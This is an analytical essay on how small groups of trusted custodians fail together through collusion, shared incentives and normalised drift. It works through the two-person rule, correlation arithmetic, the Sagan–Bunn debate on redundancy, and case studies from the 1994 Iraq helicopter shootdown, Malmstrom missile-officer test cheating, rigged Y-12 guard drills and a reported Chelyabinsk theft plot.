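# Collusion and Shared Drift Among Small Groups of Trusted Custodians

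## What mutual watch is and what it assumes

Mutual watch is any arrangement in which an organization expects trusted people to notice and stop each other's wrongdoing. Its best-known form is the two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to take part in an action or approve it. The rule is also called dual control, the four-eyes principle or two-party authorization. Armed forces apply it to nuclear weapons, banks to vaults and payments, and intelligence agencies to secret documents. AI companies have begun to apply it to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and allow anyone who copies them to run it.

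The people under such a rule are custodians, meaning people trusted with direct access to something dangerous or valuable. An insider is someone who does harm by using access they properly hold. Fences do little against insiders, who are allowed through them. Someone with similar access and knowledge might notice what an insider is doing, so organisations set custodians to watch each other. But the two custodians usually have a good deal in common, such as a shift, a boss, a set of habits and sometimes a friendship. How well the arrangement protects anything depends on how far those ties make them fail together.

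### What the rule is for

The classic example is the control of nuclear weapons. In *Two-man rule*, Wellerstein (2018) quotes the US Air Force's goal that no lone individual should be able to perform an "incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a nuclear weapon. In Titan II missile silos, the crew had to turn two keys at the same moment, and the switches were too far apart for one person to turn both. Under a 2013 US Air Force instruction, each team member must also have passed a screening programme for personal reliability, know the safety requirements of the task, and be able to detect a wrong act promptly.

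In a bank, one employee enters a payment and a second, with a separate login, checks it against the customer's instruction and releases it. The money does not move until both have acted.

Two people must agree before an act can go ahead, so either can stop it by refusing. A wrongful act can therefore go ahead only when both watchers fail on the same occasion, which is called joint failure.

Organisations want three different things from mutual watch and tend not to distinguish them. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* covers accidental and unauthorized actions in a single sentence. But stopping an error is much easier than stopping a lone insider. When the problem is an error, both people want the work done right, and whoever made the slip is usually glad to hear about it. To stop a lone insider, the watcher has to consider that a colleague may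 be a thief, and then act on that suspicion. The staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a two-person rule in 2011 to make it harder for insiders to divert nuclear material. The commissioners shelved the proposal indefinitely, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and Nuclear Terrorism*.

The official definitions barely cover people acting as a group. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* aims to prevent any lone individual from having unrestricted access. Air Force units must report a violation when a lone individual in a restricted zone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon. Two authorized people who tamper with it together do not break that rule, though they break many others.

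The difficulty of recruiting a partner is the main protection against collusion between two insiders. An insider who needs a partner must sound out a colleague, who may report the approach. That risk is a real deterrent, but it depends on the people, and no lock or key enforces it. According to Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Russia's nuclear weapons guards work under a three-man rule, so an insider there must win over two colleagues instead of one.

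### How watchers come to fail together

Collusion is an agreement, spoken or tacit, between watchers to break the rule they are meant to enforce on each other. It need not involve money. Two colleagues who routinely sign for checks the other skipped are colluding, even if neither has ever mentioned it.

A shared incentive is a reward or penalty that gives both watchers the same reason to overlook a breach, whether or not they have agreed to do so. If a branch's bonus depends on the volume of payments it processes, the preparer and the approver both gain by not questioning payments.

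Shared drift is a gradual lowering of standards across a group, so that each member's breach looks normal to the others. Two well-known but distinct ideas describe it. In *Friendly Fire*, a study of an accidental shootdown over Iraq in 1994, Snook introduced "practical drift", the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalization of deviance" in a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals between booster segments. Each time, the organisation redefined the damage as an acceptable risk (*The Normalization of Deviance*, University of Chicago Press), and the people involved sincerely believed that it was.

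The day before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. It was 36°F at liftoff, and all seven crew members died. Vaughan had looked for rule-breaking, but she explains in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she found an agency that consistently followed a clear decision-making structure. Unlike the people Snook studied, who had stopped following the written procedure, those Vaughan studied kept following theirs while the standard within it shifted. An auditor who compares practice with the rulebook has a fair chance of catching practical drift, but would probably have found NASA's paperwork in order.

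A common cause is one circumstance, such as a threat, a faulty tool or a group norm, that makes several watchers fail together. Two honest, alert approvers who read the same falsified screen will both approve. This category overlaps with shared drift, since a norm that has drifted far enough is itself a common cause.

One way to distinguish collusion, a shared incentive, shared drift and a falsified screen is to imagine replacing one of the watchers with a stranger. Collusion stops, at least for a while. A shared incentive remains, because the stranger is in line for the same bonus. Under shared drift, the stranger is startled by what the group does in the first week but has stopped noticing it by the end of the year. A falsified screen deceives the stranger as it did the original watchers.

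Some organisations go further and bring in a permanent outsider. One example is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. The known hazard is capture, a form of shared drift in which an inspector gradually adopts the interests or outlook of the organisation being inspected.

### Independence in numbers

Suppose each of two watchers fails to stop a wrongful act with probability p. If the failures are independent, both happen with probability p². When p is 1%, that is 1 in 10,000. This reduction is the whole reason for adding a second watcher.

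Now let the failures have correlation r. At r = 0, one watcher's failure says nothing about the other's, and at r = 1 they always fail together. Score each failure as 1 and each success as 0. The score then has mean p and variance p(1 − p), and r is by definition the excess of joint failure over p², divided by that variance. Rearranged:

P(both fail) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

Dividing by p gives something easier to picture, the chance that the second watcher fails given that the first already has: p + r(1 − p). For p = 1%:

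| Correlation r | Second watcher fails, given that the first has | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 2% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 11% | about 1 in 900 |
| 0.5 | 50% | about 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

A correlation of 0.1 would count as weak in most of social science, but here it removes about nine-tenths of the advantage of independence. Reducing the correlation can therefore be more worthwhile than making each watcher more reliable. If p = 1% and r = 0.1, training that halves each watcher's failure rate lowers joint failure to about 1 in 1,900, while cutting r to 0.01 without changing p lowers it to 1 in 5,000. Psychologists have tested in the laboratory how independent paired checkers are, and organisations have ways of lowering r, such as rotating partners.

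Reliability engineers often use a different model, built around the common cause. A share b of each watcher's failures comes from events that hit everyone at once, and the rest strike separately. With n watchers:

P(all fail) ≈ b·p + ((1 − b)·p)ⁿ

If b = 0.1 and p = 1%, one watcher fails with probability 0.01 and two fail together with probability 0.00108, a ninefold improvement. A third watcher lowers the probability only to 0.00100, and adding more cannot bring it below b·p. For a pair, the two models nearly agree (0.00108 at b = 0.1, 0.00109 at r = 0.1), so r can be read roughly as the share of one watcher's failures that the other also has.

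Both formulas optimistically treat failure as a matter of chance. Bunn points out that security, unlike ordinary safety, has to cope with "intelligent human beings" who may think of something the designers did not. An insider can wait for a night when the partner is exhausted, or is a friend. A failure rate averaged over ordinary shifts is a poor estimate of the risk on that night. Once the two watchers have agreed to act together, r is 1 for that act and the second watcher adds no protection. At best, the 1 in 10,000 figure applies to honest mistakes by people with little in common.

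### Sagan's case against adding guards

After September 11, 2001, many experts urged the US government to put more guards on nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned against this "most simple, and most tempting" solution. Redundancy means duplicating a component so that one copy can cover for another. Sagan argued that it can backfire in three ways: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

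A common-mode error is a fault that makes all the components fail at once. In Sagan's aircraft example, each extra engine lowers the chance that every engine stops but raises the chance that one catches fire and brings the aircraft down. Similarly, an extra guard backs up the others but might also be working for the attackers. Bunn and Sagan returned to this problem in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, citing a database in which guards accounted for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

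This claim is harsher than the common-cause formula, in which the floor stays the same as watchers are added. Here the floor rises with each added watcher. A two-person rule reduces the effect, since one disloyal custodian is no longer enough. But the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of people. Ten custodians make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190.

Social shirking is the tendency to put in less effort when others are doing the same job. The designer Don Norman, summarising Sagan's argument in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because switches were installed upside-down. Reviews by more than 100 people had missed the mistake. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the reason they missed it, which is a plausible guess.

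Overcompensation means taking more risk because a safeguard has been added. Norman's example is the driver who puts on a seat belt and speeds up. A bank that trusts its approvers might likewise raise the limit on what they can release. Norman adds a mechanism of his own, the dedicated worker, who props open a locked door with a waste basket to get the job done. Much practical drift presumably begins when conscientious people are in a hurry.

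### The helicopters over Iraq, 1994

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. According to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the military inquiries by Congress's General Accounting Office, the F-15 pilots twice reported unknown radar contacts to an AWACS, the radar aircraft controlling the area. Its crew knew that Black Hawks were nearby but did not mention them. Each pilot then made a single pass, at a speed, height and distance that made him unlikely to see the helicopters' markings.

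The lead pilot decided that the helicopters were Iraqi Hinds and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman radioed "tally two". Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the lead pilot took this as confirmation, but the wingman later testified that he meant only that he saw two helicopters. He had not identified them and did not say so, and then he fired too.

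The lead pilot made the identification and got it wrong. The wingman deferred to him instead of offering a judgement of his own, and the lead pilot then treated that deference as a second opinion. The apparent double check was therefore a single, mistaken identification.

Shirking fits some of the people on the AWACS at least as well. The crew was on its first day working together, so two experienced "shadow" staff had come along to help. One was on a break in the galley, and the other was napping after reading a book. An officer on board had the authority to stop the engagement. The pilots' orders required them to report to him, but they did not, and he gave no command.

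One controller was supposed to hand aircraft over to another as they entered the no-fly zone, but nobody handed over the helicopters. Snook blames a broken computer terminal that had disrupted the two controllers' communication. Leveson and colleagues reply that crews normally skipped the handover for helicopters even when the controllers sat side by side, a shortcut that had probably developed because the helicopters seldom went far into the zone. This shortcut is a better example of practical drift than the broken terminal. A shared incentive may also have contributed. Officials told GAO that rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots had intensified, and one thought it might explain the rush to shoot.

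It is hard to know how much of this was shirking in Sagan's sense, because the pilots were under investigation for negligent homicide and their explanations changed within a week. The failure came to light at once because 26 people were dead, and the Secretary of Defense ordered an inquiry the same day. The wingman had been the person best placed to say, before the missiles were fired, that nobody had confirmed anything, but his contribution was testimony afterward.

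### How strong are the effects?

Bunn agreed with Sagan that guards affect one another's performance and added other reasons for worry, including overtime and rushed background checks, but objected that nobody had measured how strong any of these effects are. Sagan's shirking model starts with one guard who is 75 percent effective and subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. If the force fails only when every guard fails, it is 84 percent effective with two guards, 83 percent with three, and zero with six. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added. The force's effectiveness then rises to about 92 percent at five guards and declines gradually after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100 percent and stays there for any plausible number of guards.

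Even by Sagan's own numbers, two guards do better than one, although shirking removes most of the gain from adding the second. Two guards who didn't shirk would have reached 94 percent.

Bunn also thought that a larger guard force could make each guard perform better. Guards at some US nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned. A larger force might stand and fight, and it would also have enough people to staff a two-man rule. Bunn wanted data from mock attacks, but conceded that guards who know they are being tested are unlikely to shirk.

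Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, turned Sagan's three mechanisms into a simulation and found support for one and partial support for another. The simulation begins with eight guards at a site that needs ten, and managers who hire whenever security looks too low. In the run with common-mode error, the chance of infiltration rises as the force outgrows the supervisors' capacity to control it. Security improves for a while, then falls before reaching its target. The managers respond by hiring more guards, which makes security worse until the budget runs out.

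Shirking alone produced no such reversal. The site still reached its target, but with far more guards than it should have needed, and shirking did deepen the damage when Ghaffarzadegan combined it with infiltration. This result depends on the assumption that each guard's effectiveness levels off at 55 percent instead of falling to zero, which is more or less what Bunn and Sagan had disagreed about. The result also describes only where the site ends up, and adding guards can reduce protection along the way. In the model, twelve guards are together worth 8.4 fully effective ones, less than the ten they replaced, and the force has to reach eighteen before it is ahead again. Two watchers on a one-person job are together worth 1.1 fully effective ones.

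Overcompensation also backfired only in combination with how managers responded to it. Managers who felt safe took on more risky facilities, which kept the site permanently close to the point where infiltration could make it fail.

The reversal disappeared when Ghaffarzadegan let supervision grow along with the guard force. The curve linking thin supervision to infiltration is also an assumption, so the result is a reason to supervise the guards, but it doesn't measure how much supervision helps.

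## Missile launch officers who cheated together at Malmstrom, 2013–2014

Nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana took three written tests a month, instructors watched them in a simulator, and outside teams inspected the base. Despite this supervision, some of the officers shared test answers with each other from November 2011 to November 2013. Dozens of their colleagues took part or knew. The Air Force discovered the cheating only because of a drug investigation.

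### Two officers, ten missiles

Malmstrom, one of three US bases for Minuteman III intercontinental missiles, had 150 of them. Each of its three squadrons ran 50 missiles from five underground launch control centres, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*. A commander and a deputy staffed each centre for 24 hours at a time and directly controlled ten missiles. They were typically between 22 and 27 years old. Their job was to wait for an order from the president and, if it came, to check the codes, turn keys and flip switches. In NPR's *Ex-Missile Crew Members Say Cheating Is Part Of The Culture*, former officers said a launch would take about a minute.

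The two-person rule covers what happens inside the launch centre. Outside it, officers watch each other under the Personnel Reliability Program, through which the Defense Department screens and monitors everyone with access to nuclear weapons. The program depends partly on crew members disclosing anything that might disqualify someone, which officers at Malmstrom failed to do. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear missiles and bombers, said in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) that this duty included reporting knowledge of a leaked test.

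Each test had about 30 questions and a pass mark of 90 percent, so an officer could miss three and still pass. The questions covered codes, missile operations and emergency war orders, the messages that direct missile targeting and launch. Anyone who failed had to retrain and pass before going back on alert.

In practice, a bare pass could hurt a career. Lieutenant Daniel Sharp, who served at F.E. Warren, the missile base in Wyoming, remembered hearing that a 90 made him a "D student", according to NPR's *To Stop Cheating, Nuclear Officers Ditch The Grades* (2014). Nothing happens when an alert goes well, so commanders had little besides mistakes and test scores to distinguish one officer from another, Fujii-Takamoto explains in *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (2016). Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that commanders were using the scores as the main, and perhaps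 the only, basis for promotion (U.S. Department of Defense, *Defense Department Press Briefing in the Pentagon Briefing Room by Secretary James*, 2014). One wrong answer in 30, a score of 96.7 percent, could put an officer behind a rival with none.

### How the answers travelled

Four junior officers, whom investigators nicknamed "the librarians", were at the center of the exchange and sent out answers by text message, according to *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014). One text included a photograph of a classified answer. The Center for Public Integrity reported that ten officers had sent or received a classified answer without safeguards, so the ring was leaking secrets as well as cheating. Officers could take their phones into the test room, and their commanders had not considered how the phones could be misused.

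Missile officers had been cheating long before phones made it faster. NPR interviewed eight former officers whose service spanned decades, and seven admitted to some kind of cheating. Some officers hid answers in their flight suits, but most often a senior officer looked over a junior's answers before the junior handed them in and pointed out which ones to check again. Edward Warren, who served at the Wyoming base from 2009 to 2013, received this help as a young officer and gave it as a commander. Deputies usually became commanders after about two years, so those who had received help could soon give it.

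Before Warren reached his first base, an instructor warned him about the cheating. He was "repulsed", but later joined in. Investigators found that instructors at Vandenberg, the California base where launch officers train, had "conditioned" some students to expect help on tests. Those students had less reason to be shocked by the cheating when they arrived, and so less reason to report it.

### How the Air Force found out

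In 2013 the Air Force Office of Special Investigations, the service's criminal investigators, was investigating two officers at Edwards Air Force Base in California in a drug case. Their phones contained messages to or from 11 officers at six other bases, including two at Malmstrom. Agents examined phones from Malmstrom and found test answers on them.

No crew partner helped uncover the cheating. Colonel Robert Stanley, who commanded the missile wing at Malmstrom, complained in his resignation letter that not "one solitary airman" had told a superior. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Department of Defense Press Briefing on the Status of Air Force Investigations* (2014), investigators approached the whole Malmstrom crew force after the discovery, and 17 officers admitted at least knowing that someone had shared test material. Evidently, some officers who had never volunteered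 anything would answer a direct question.

Those 17, together with one sender and 16 recipients, made up the 34 officers the Air Force announced on January 15, 2014. By January 30 it had 92 suspects. Lieutenant General James Holmes then led a commander-directed investigation, an inquiry that a senior commander orders into subordinate forces. Of 98 cases, criminal investigators kept ten and Holmes reviewed 88, upholding 79 and dismissing nine. The counts changed after Holmes reported, and *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* (Harper, 2014) gives the final tally in March as 100 officers, with 82 cases upheld, nine dismissed and nine still with the criminal investigators.

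Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* breaks down the 79:

| What the officer did | Officers |
|---|---|
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Asked for answers and did not get them | 3 |
| Received answers | 30 |
| Knew and did not report it | 5 |

Forty-four of the officers sent answers or asked for them. Another 30 received answers, apparently without asking, and Wilson said some recipients had deleted them. Five others knew about the cheating but did nothing. In January, The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Force cheating scandal* had described about 40 officers as directly involved and the rest as having known and kept quiet. That roughly matches the later breakdown if the 30 recipients are counted among those who kept quiet.

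Malmstrom had roughly 190 launch officers (estimates ran from 183 to 200), so the 79 implicated were about two in five. If commanders had assigned two-person crews at random, about 17 percent of crews would have had two implicated members and 49 percent would have had exactly one. Real crews were not random, but many of the 79 must have spent long shifts beside someone the investigation never implicated. Some of those partners may have known more than they admitted.

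The silence is hard to explain as separate lapses. If each of the 79 officers had independently had a 5 percent chance of speaking up over the two years, the chance that none would do so would have been under 2 percent. Total silence is more likely than not only if each officer's chance was below about 1 in 100. Either almost nobody there would ever have reported a colleague, or something they had in common kept them quiet. This inference needs some caution, because a ring reported in its first month never grows to 79 people or becomes a scandal.

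### Why nobody spoke up

Holmes mainly blamed the leadership's demand for perfection. Senior officers had called for a "zero defect" culture, which Holmes considered unobtainable. Crews believed that any error could end a career, so they hid their weaknesses instead of working on them. The structure of the squadrons also contributed. They consisted mostly of lieutenants and captains, with one or two lieutenant colonels at the top and very few majors in between, and the young officers came to feel more loyal to each other than to their leaders or the organisation.

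The line between help and cheating was also unclear. Crews worked as a team on alert but took their tests individually. Deputies had the same training and tests as their more experienced commanders, which put pressure on the commanders to help them. The bond that crewmates relied on in their work therefore also gave them a way to cheat.

The leaders' role is disputed. Investigators concluded that no commander took part in the specific forms of cheating at Malmstrom or knew about them. But 60.2 percent of the missile officers they surveyed agreed to some degree that squadron leaders knew of improper behaviour, and another 10.4 percent declined to answer. One crew member called the squadron's leaders "just another generation of cheaters". Both findings could be true if the leaders knew about the quiet checking of answers, which some had probably done themselves, but not about the texts. Fujii-Takamoto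 warns that the scandal was already public when Malmstrom's officers took the survey, which may have made them more willing to admit problems.

Competition for promotion did not break the ring, though an honest officer stood to gain by exposing the cheats. Loyalty partly explains this, but there is probably another reason. The Air Force treated silence as an offence in itself, and anyone who had accepted a hint as a young deputy had something to hide. After a month of saying nothing, an officer who came forward would also have had to explain the delay. A strict duty to report may work well at first but later deter those who have stayed silent, unless they can come forward late without ruining themselves.

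Wilson put more weight on the librarians, telling reporters that without those four the incident would probably never have happened. Their role explains how answers reached so many phones so quickly, but not why dozens of officers were willing to receive them. Fujii-Takamoto makes much the same objection. Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer, noted in the Observer-Reporter that three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants and so "probably not pioneers". The investigation does not include the librarians' own reasons, because all four hired lawyers at the outset and investigators could not interview them.

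The case combines collusion by text message, a shared incentive to score well and a drift in standards that had begun years earlier. The drift probably extended beyond Malmstrom. Holmes's team found no evidence of cheating at the other two missile bases, but it relied mostly on asking people there. When reporters pressed Wilson on whether anyone had searched phones at those bases, Wilson said investigators had followed the evidence, which had not led there. A phone search would not reveal a senior officer glancing at a junior's answer sheet, so Warren's account of the Wyoming base is better evidence than the failure to find texts there.

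### Could they still do the job?

James maintained that some airmen had failed but the nuclear mission had not. Retest results are decent evidence for the second claim. Within days of the discovery, the Air Force gave launch officers at all three bases a surprise test prepared by higher headquarters. Of the first 100 to take it, 97 passed. *Missileer Retesting Nearly Complete* (Garamone, 2014) reports that 21 of 472 officers had failed, a pass rate of 95.6 percent, which was in line with past results. The average score was 95 percent, comfortably above the passing mark, though many of these officers had learned to regard that score as a failure.

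Wilson later said that the entire crew force had taken the retest, but Garamone reported that the 34 officers then under suspension did not, so the result does not cover the first group caught. Most of the other 58 suspects were presumably still on duty and took it.

The simulator sessions are stronger evidence, since nobody can text answers to a crew working through a launch procedure in front of instructors. The former officers who admitted cheating to NPR agreed that most of their colleagues knew the job. Malmstrom failed a nuclear inspection in August 2013 over a security scenario, but it earned the highest possible grade on the repeat in October and an "excellent" in another inspection in November. The cheating was still going on during these inspections, and the inspectors missed it. In April 2013, PBS reported, a Pentagon advisory group had described the nuclear Air Force as "thoroughly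 professional, disciplined". But that same spring, according to IDGA, a leaked email from an officer at Minot, the missile base in North Dakota, suggested that some crew members were unwilling to report rule-breakers.

Nobody is known to have breached the launch controls. An officer who would let a colleague copy an answer might still stop that colleague from tampering with a missile, because allowing it would look like treason rather than kindness. The cheating is therefore only weak evidence that a crew would have failed to enforce the two-person rule.

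It is much stronger evidence against the reliability program, which needs colleagues to report small, awkward problems long before a serious incident. According to Wilson, three of the four librarians were also suspects in the drug case, and the program is supposed to catch drug use. The drug investigation reached Malmstrom through messages on phones in California. Officials would not discuss the details, so it is unclear whether the suspects' crewmates knew about any drugs.

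### Penalties and reforms

On March 27, 2014, the Air Force removed nine commanders and senior staff at Malmstrom, nearly the whole operational chain of command, and accepted Stanley's resignation. None of them had cheated. The nine lost their posts for failing to supervise their crews but could stay in the service. Nobody above the wing was punished over the cheating.

The junior officers faced possible courts-martial, but most received much lighter punishment. *A year later* (Lowther, 2015) reports that 16 had received nonjudicial punishment, consisting of a reprimand and lost pay. Most of the others had received milder administrative penalties, and four cases were still open. At the time of the firings, officials estimated that 30 to 40 of the junior officers could retrain and return to missile duty, the Flathead Beacon reported.

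The Air Force first moved test writing from the individual wings to the headquarters above all three and changed how proctors ran the test sessions. It then made the tests pass/fail and stopped recording scores. Later it replaced the monthly tests with an extra simulator session in which crews could make mistakes without losing their place on alert. It also added two mid-level officers to each squadron to narrow the gap between the crews and their commanders.

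These changes addressed the reasons for cheating. The Air Force did less to improve reporting. It mostly held a day devoted to core values and reminded airmen that they could report anonymously to the inspector general. Two other changes may have worked against reporting. An officer's reputation among peers now counted toward promotion, according to the training chief at the Wyoming base, and reporting a friend is likely to damage it. The Air Force also dropped some of the reliability program's requirements to report to higher levels and gave local commands more oversight responsibility, although local commanders had missed the cheating.

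Lowther had served on Holmes's team and returned to the three bases a year later to interview more than 50 people. By then the Air Force had carried out or begun 98 percent of the recommendations from a parallel review of conditions in the missile force, faster than Lowther had expected. Some experienced officers worried that the next set of leaders would move the money elsewhere. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who campaigned against nuclear weapons, doubted that new grading rules could do much for crews who felt like "orphans of the Air Force".

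Lowther gives no figures on whether officers had become more willing to report each other. A drop in cheating would not show that they had, because under pass/fail grading anyone who can score 90 without help no longer has a reason to copy.

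## Nuclear guards and workers who acted together

The officers at Malmstrom cheated on written tests, while guards at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, knew about mock attacks in advance. Mock attacks are the best test of a nuclear site's defences. Y-12 makes parts for every US nuclear warhead and stores large amounts of bomb-grade uranium.

### The mock attacks at Y-12

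On June 26, 2003, Y-12's guards repelled four simulated assaults, although computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. The site's federal manager found the result suspicious, started an inquiry and then asked the Energy Department's inspector general for help.

Two guard supervisors who took part in the defence had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). The order of the attacks was supposed to be secret, but anyone who had seen the simulations could tell from early events which attack was under way. After the first attack, word of the order of the other three spread among the lower ranks as well.

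The guards worked for a contractor, Wackenhut. Its senior vice president, Jean Burleson, said in the Associated Press' *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* that the two supervisors were filling in for absent colleagues, who had gone over the same material with other supervisors two weeks earlier. This is an odd defence, because it means that more people had seen the plans, some of them earlier.

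Inspectors then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described rigged exercises going back to the mid-1980s:

- **Advance information.** Managers told guards which building and wall the attackers would hit, what they were after and whether they would stage a diversion. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, guards learned the target, the exact number of attackers and the place of the diversion about three weeks ahead. They could park trucks where they would need cover. Sometimes a guard tailed the mock attackers as they toured the site to prepare.
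- **Substitution.** Managers replaced weaker guards on the roster with their best ones. They also armed relief staff, who normally covered for sick leave and medical appointments, and kept them on stand-by. This added six or seven defenders who would not have been there in a real attack.
- **Disabled sensors.** Participants wore laser gear that registered a simulated fatal shot and put the wearer out of the exercise. Guards took out the batteries, put them in backwards, or covered the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline.

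The evidence for June 2003 is solid. The other allegations rest on testimony that the inspectors found credible but could not support with documents. Two Wackenhut employees whom witnesses had named denied leaking anything. They said that guards trained on the site's weakest points, which the exercises also attacked, so a guard who did not know this might suspect a leak. That could explain why training concentrated on one building, but it does not explain the Vaseline or how guards knew the number of attackers. A Wackenhut official had also admitted the use of stand-by guards, though the company said it had changed its procedures after learning of the practice in 2000 or 2001.

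The testimony about the cheating covers several contractors before Wackenhut, which took over only in January 2000. Bunn and Sagan, writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, nevertheless attribute the cheating to Wackenhut over many years. Because the cheating continued after a change of employer, it looks more like shared drift in the guard force than one company's scheme.

Wackenhut had a financial reason to keep it going. The Associated Press reported that the company received $2.2 million in award fees and an "outstanding" rating for the period through July 2003. The fee depended on an evaluation of the company's work in general, so the exercises earned some unknown part of it, although Bunn and Sagan describe the money as bonuses for the exercises. The fee went to the company, and Bunn and Sagan say only that the results possibly affected the guards' own bonuses. The guards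 may have wanted to win even without a bonus. Ronald Timm, a security consultant who had worked with the Energy Department, told the Associated Press that most guard forces hate to lose and will go to great lengths to avoid it, because a loss counts against them. Both managers and guards therefore benefited from a win. Wackenhut staff also helped plan the exercises that tested the company's own guards.

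The person who exposed the June 2003 leak was not a member of the guard force and could compare the result with a prediction. No guard is known to have reported anything beforehand, though several talked once inspectors asked, much as officers at Malmstrom did. Burleson remarked that nobody would have made an issue of the exercise if the guards had lost. That is probably true but not reassuring, because guards who cheated just enough to win the two attacks they were expected to win would have aroused no suspicion.

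The penalties seem to have been light. SecurityInfoWatch reported that Representative Edolphus Towns asked at a later congressional hearing how Wackenhut could be caught cheating on a drill and still score 97 or 98 on its evaluation.

In July 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four layers of fencing at Y-12 and hammered on the wall of a building full of bomb-grade uranium. Bunn and Sagan explain that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and that the cameras for checking alarms had been broken for months. Guards inside heard the hammering and, without colluding, made the same mistake of assuming it was construction work, although it was not yet dawn.

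In August, Energy Department inspectors found a copy of their own written test in a patrol vehicle the day before guards were due to take it. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reports that the test and its answers had reached captains, lieutenants and ordinary officers. The inspector general found no proof that anyone meant to cheat, but doubted the witnesses who denied it. The Center for Public Integrity reported that one contract official who also worked at another high-security site had shared test material there too.

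### The attempted theft in Chelyabinsk

Much less is public about the Russian case, and it may never have happened. In December 1998 Major General Valeriy Tretyakov, head of the Federal Security Service (FSB) in Chelyabinsk province, announced that the FSB had stopped a group of workers at a nuclear facility from stealing 18.5 kg of nuclear material, which he did not identify. *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) traces who confirmed which parts of the account. The Ministry of Atomic Energy privately denied the story until 1999, when Viktor Yerastov, its head of nuclear accounting, discussed the attempt in an interview. In 2000 another ministry official told Bunn that the material was highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235).

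Neither the enrichment level nor the name of the facility is public, and Potter and Sokova found no report of a trial or conviction. Some Russian researchers suspected that the local FSB had invented the plot to impress headquarters, because the announcement came two days before the annual holiday of Russia's secret services. Some key US government analysts still believed the plot was real. Yerastov's confirmation is some evidence that it was, because the ministry ran the facilities and the story embarrassed it, but he may have been relying on the FSB.

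In 2002, the US National Intelligence Council listed the case among actual thefts, though it was at most a failed attempt. Bunn and Sagan use the case as an example of an insider conspiracy without mentioning the doubts about it.

If the plot was real, it would be most useful to know how the FSB learned of it. A conspirator may have talked, or a colleague may have reported an invitation to join, but nothing published establishes which. In a smaller case, thieves took 4.5 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent from the Sevmorput naval shipyard in November 1993. The following June, a suspect's brother asked a co-worker to help find a buyer, and the co-worker told the authorities. The thieves failed because they involved another person, but by then they had had the uranium for seven months.

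### Why plans assume a lone insider

Nuclear regulators commonly set a design basis threat, a list of the adversaries and tactics a site must be able to defeat. Bunn and Sagan report that many security systems are built to stop threats involving no more than one insider.

Bunn and Harrell (2014), in *Threat Perceptions and Drivers of Change in Nuclear Security Around the World*, asked experts how credible they found various adversaries. They carried out the survey in 2012 and got answers from 18 countries, usually from one person in each. Most respondents managed security at a site with weapons-usable material or worked for a regulator. The results by country were:

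| Adversary | Highly credible | Somewhat | Modestly | Incredible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single insider | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Small group of outsiders | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Single outsider | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Large group of outsiders | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Small group of insiders | 1 | 3 | 8 | 6 |

Bunn and Sagan wrote that no one in this survey rated multiple insiders as highly credible, but the survey's chart shows one country in that column. Bunn and Harrell averaged the answers of the two American and three Russian experts, but rounding cannot explain the discrepancy, because an average can round up to the top rating only if at least one expert chose it. So either the chart or the sentence is wrong. The error makes little difference to the overall result, since experts from 14 of the 18 countries considered a group of insiders modestly credible at best.

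It is less clear what respondents meant by "credible." When Bunn and Harrell talked to them about lone outsiders, those who rated the threat highly credible reasoned that people acting alone carry out many shootings and bombings, so one might attack a nuclear site too. Many of those who rated it not credible meant that their own site's security could stop such a person. Confidence in security can hardly explain why experts took a group of insiders less seriously than a single insider, because a group is harder to stop. Experts who worried about one insider but not several presumably thought that groups seldom form.

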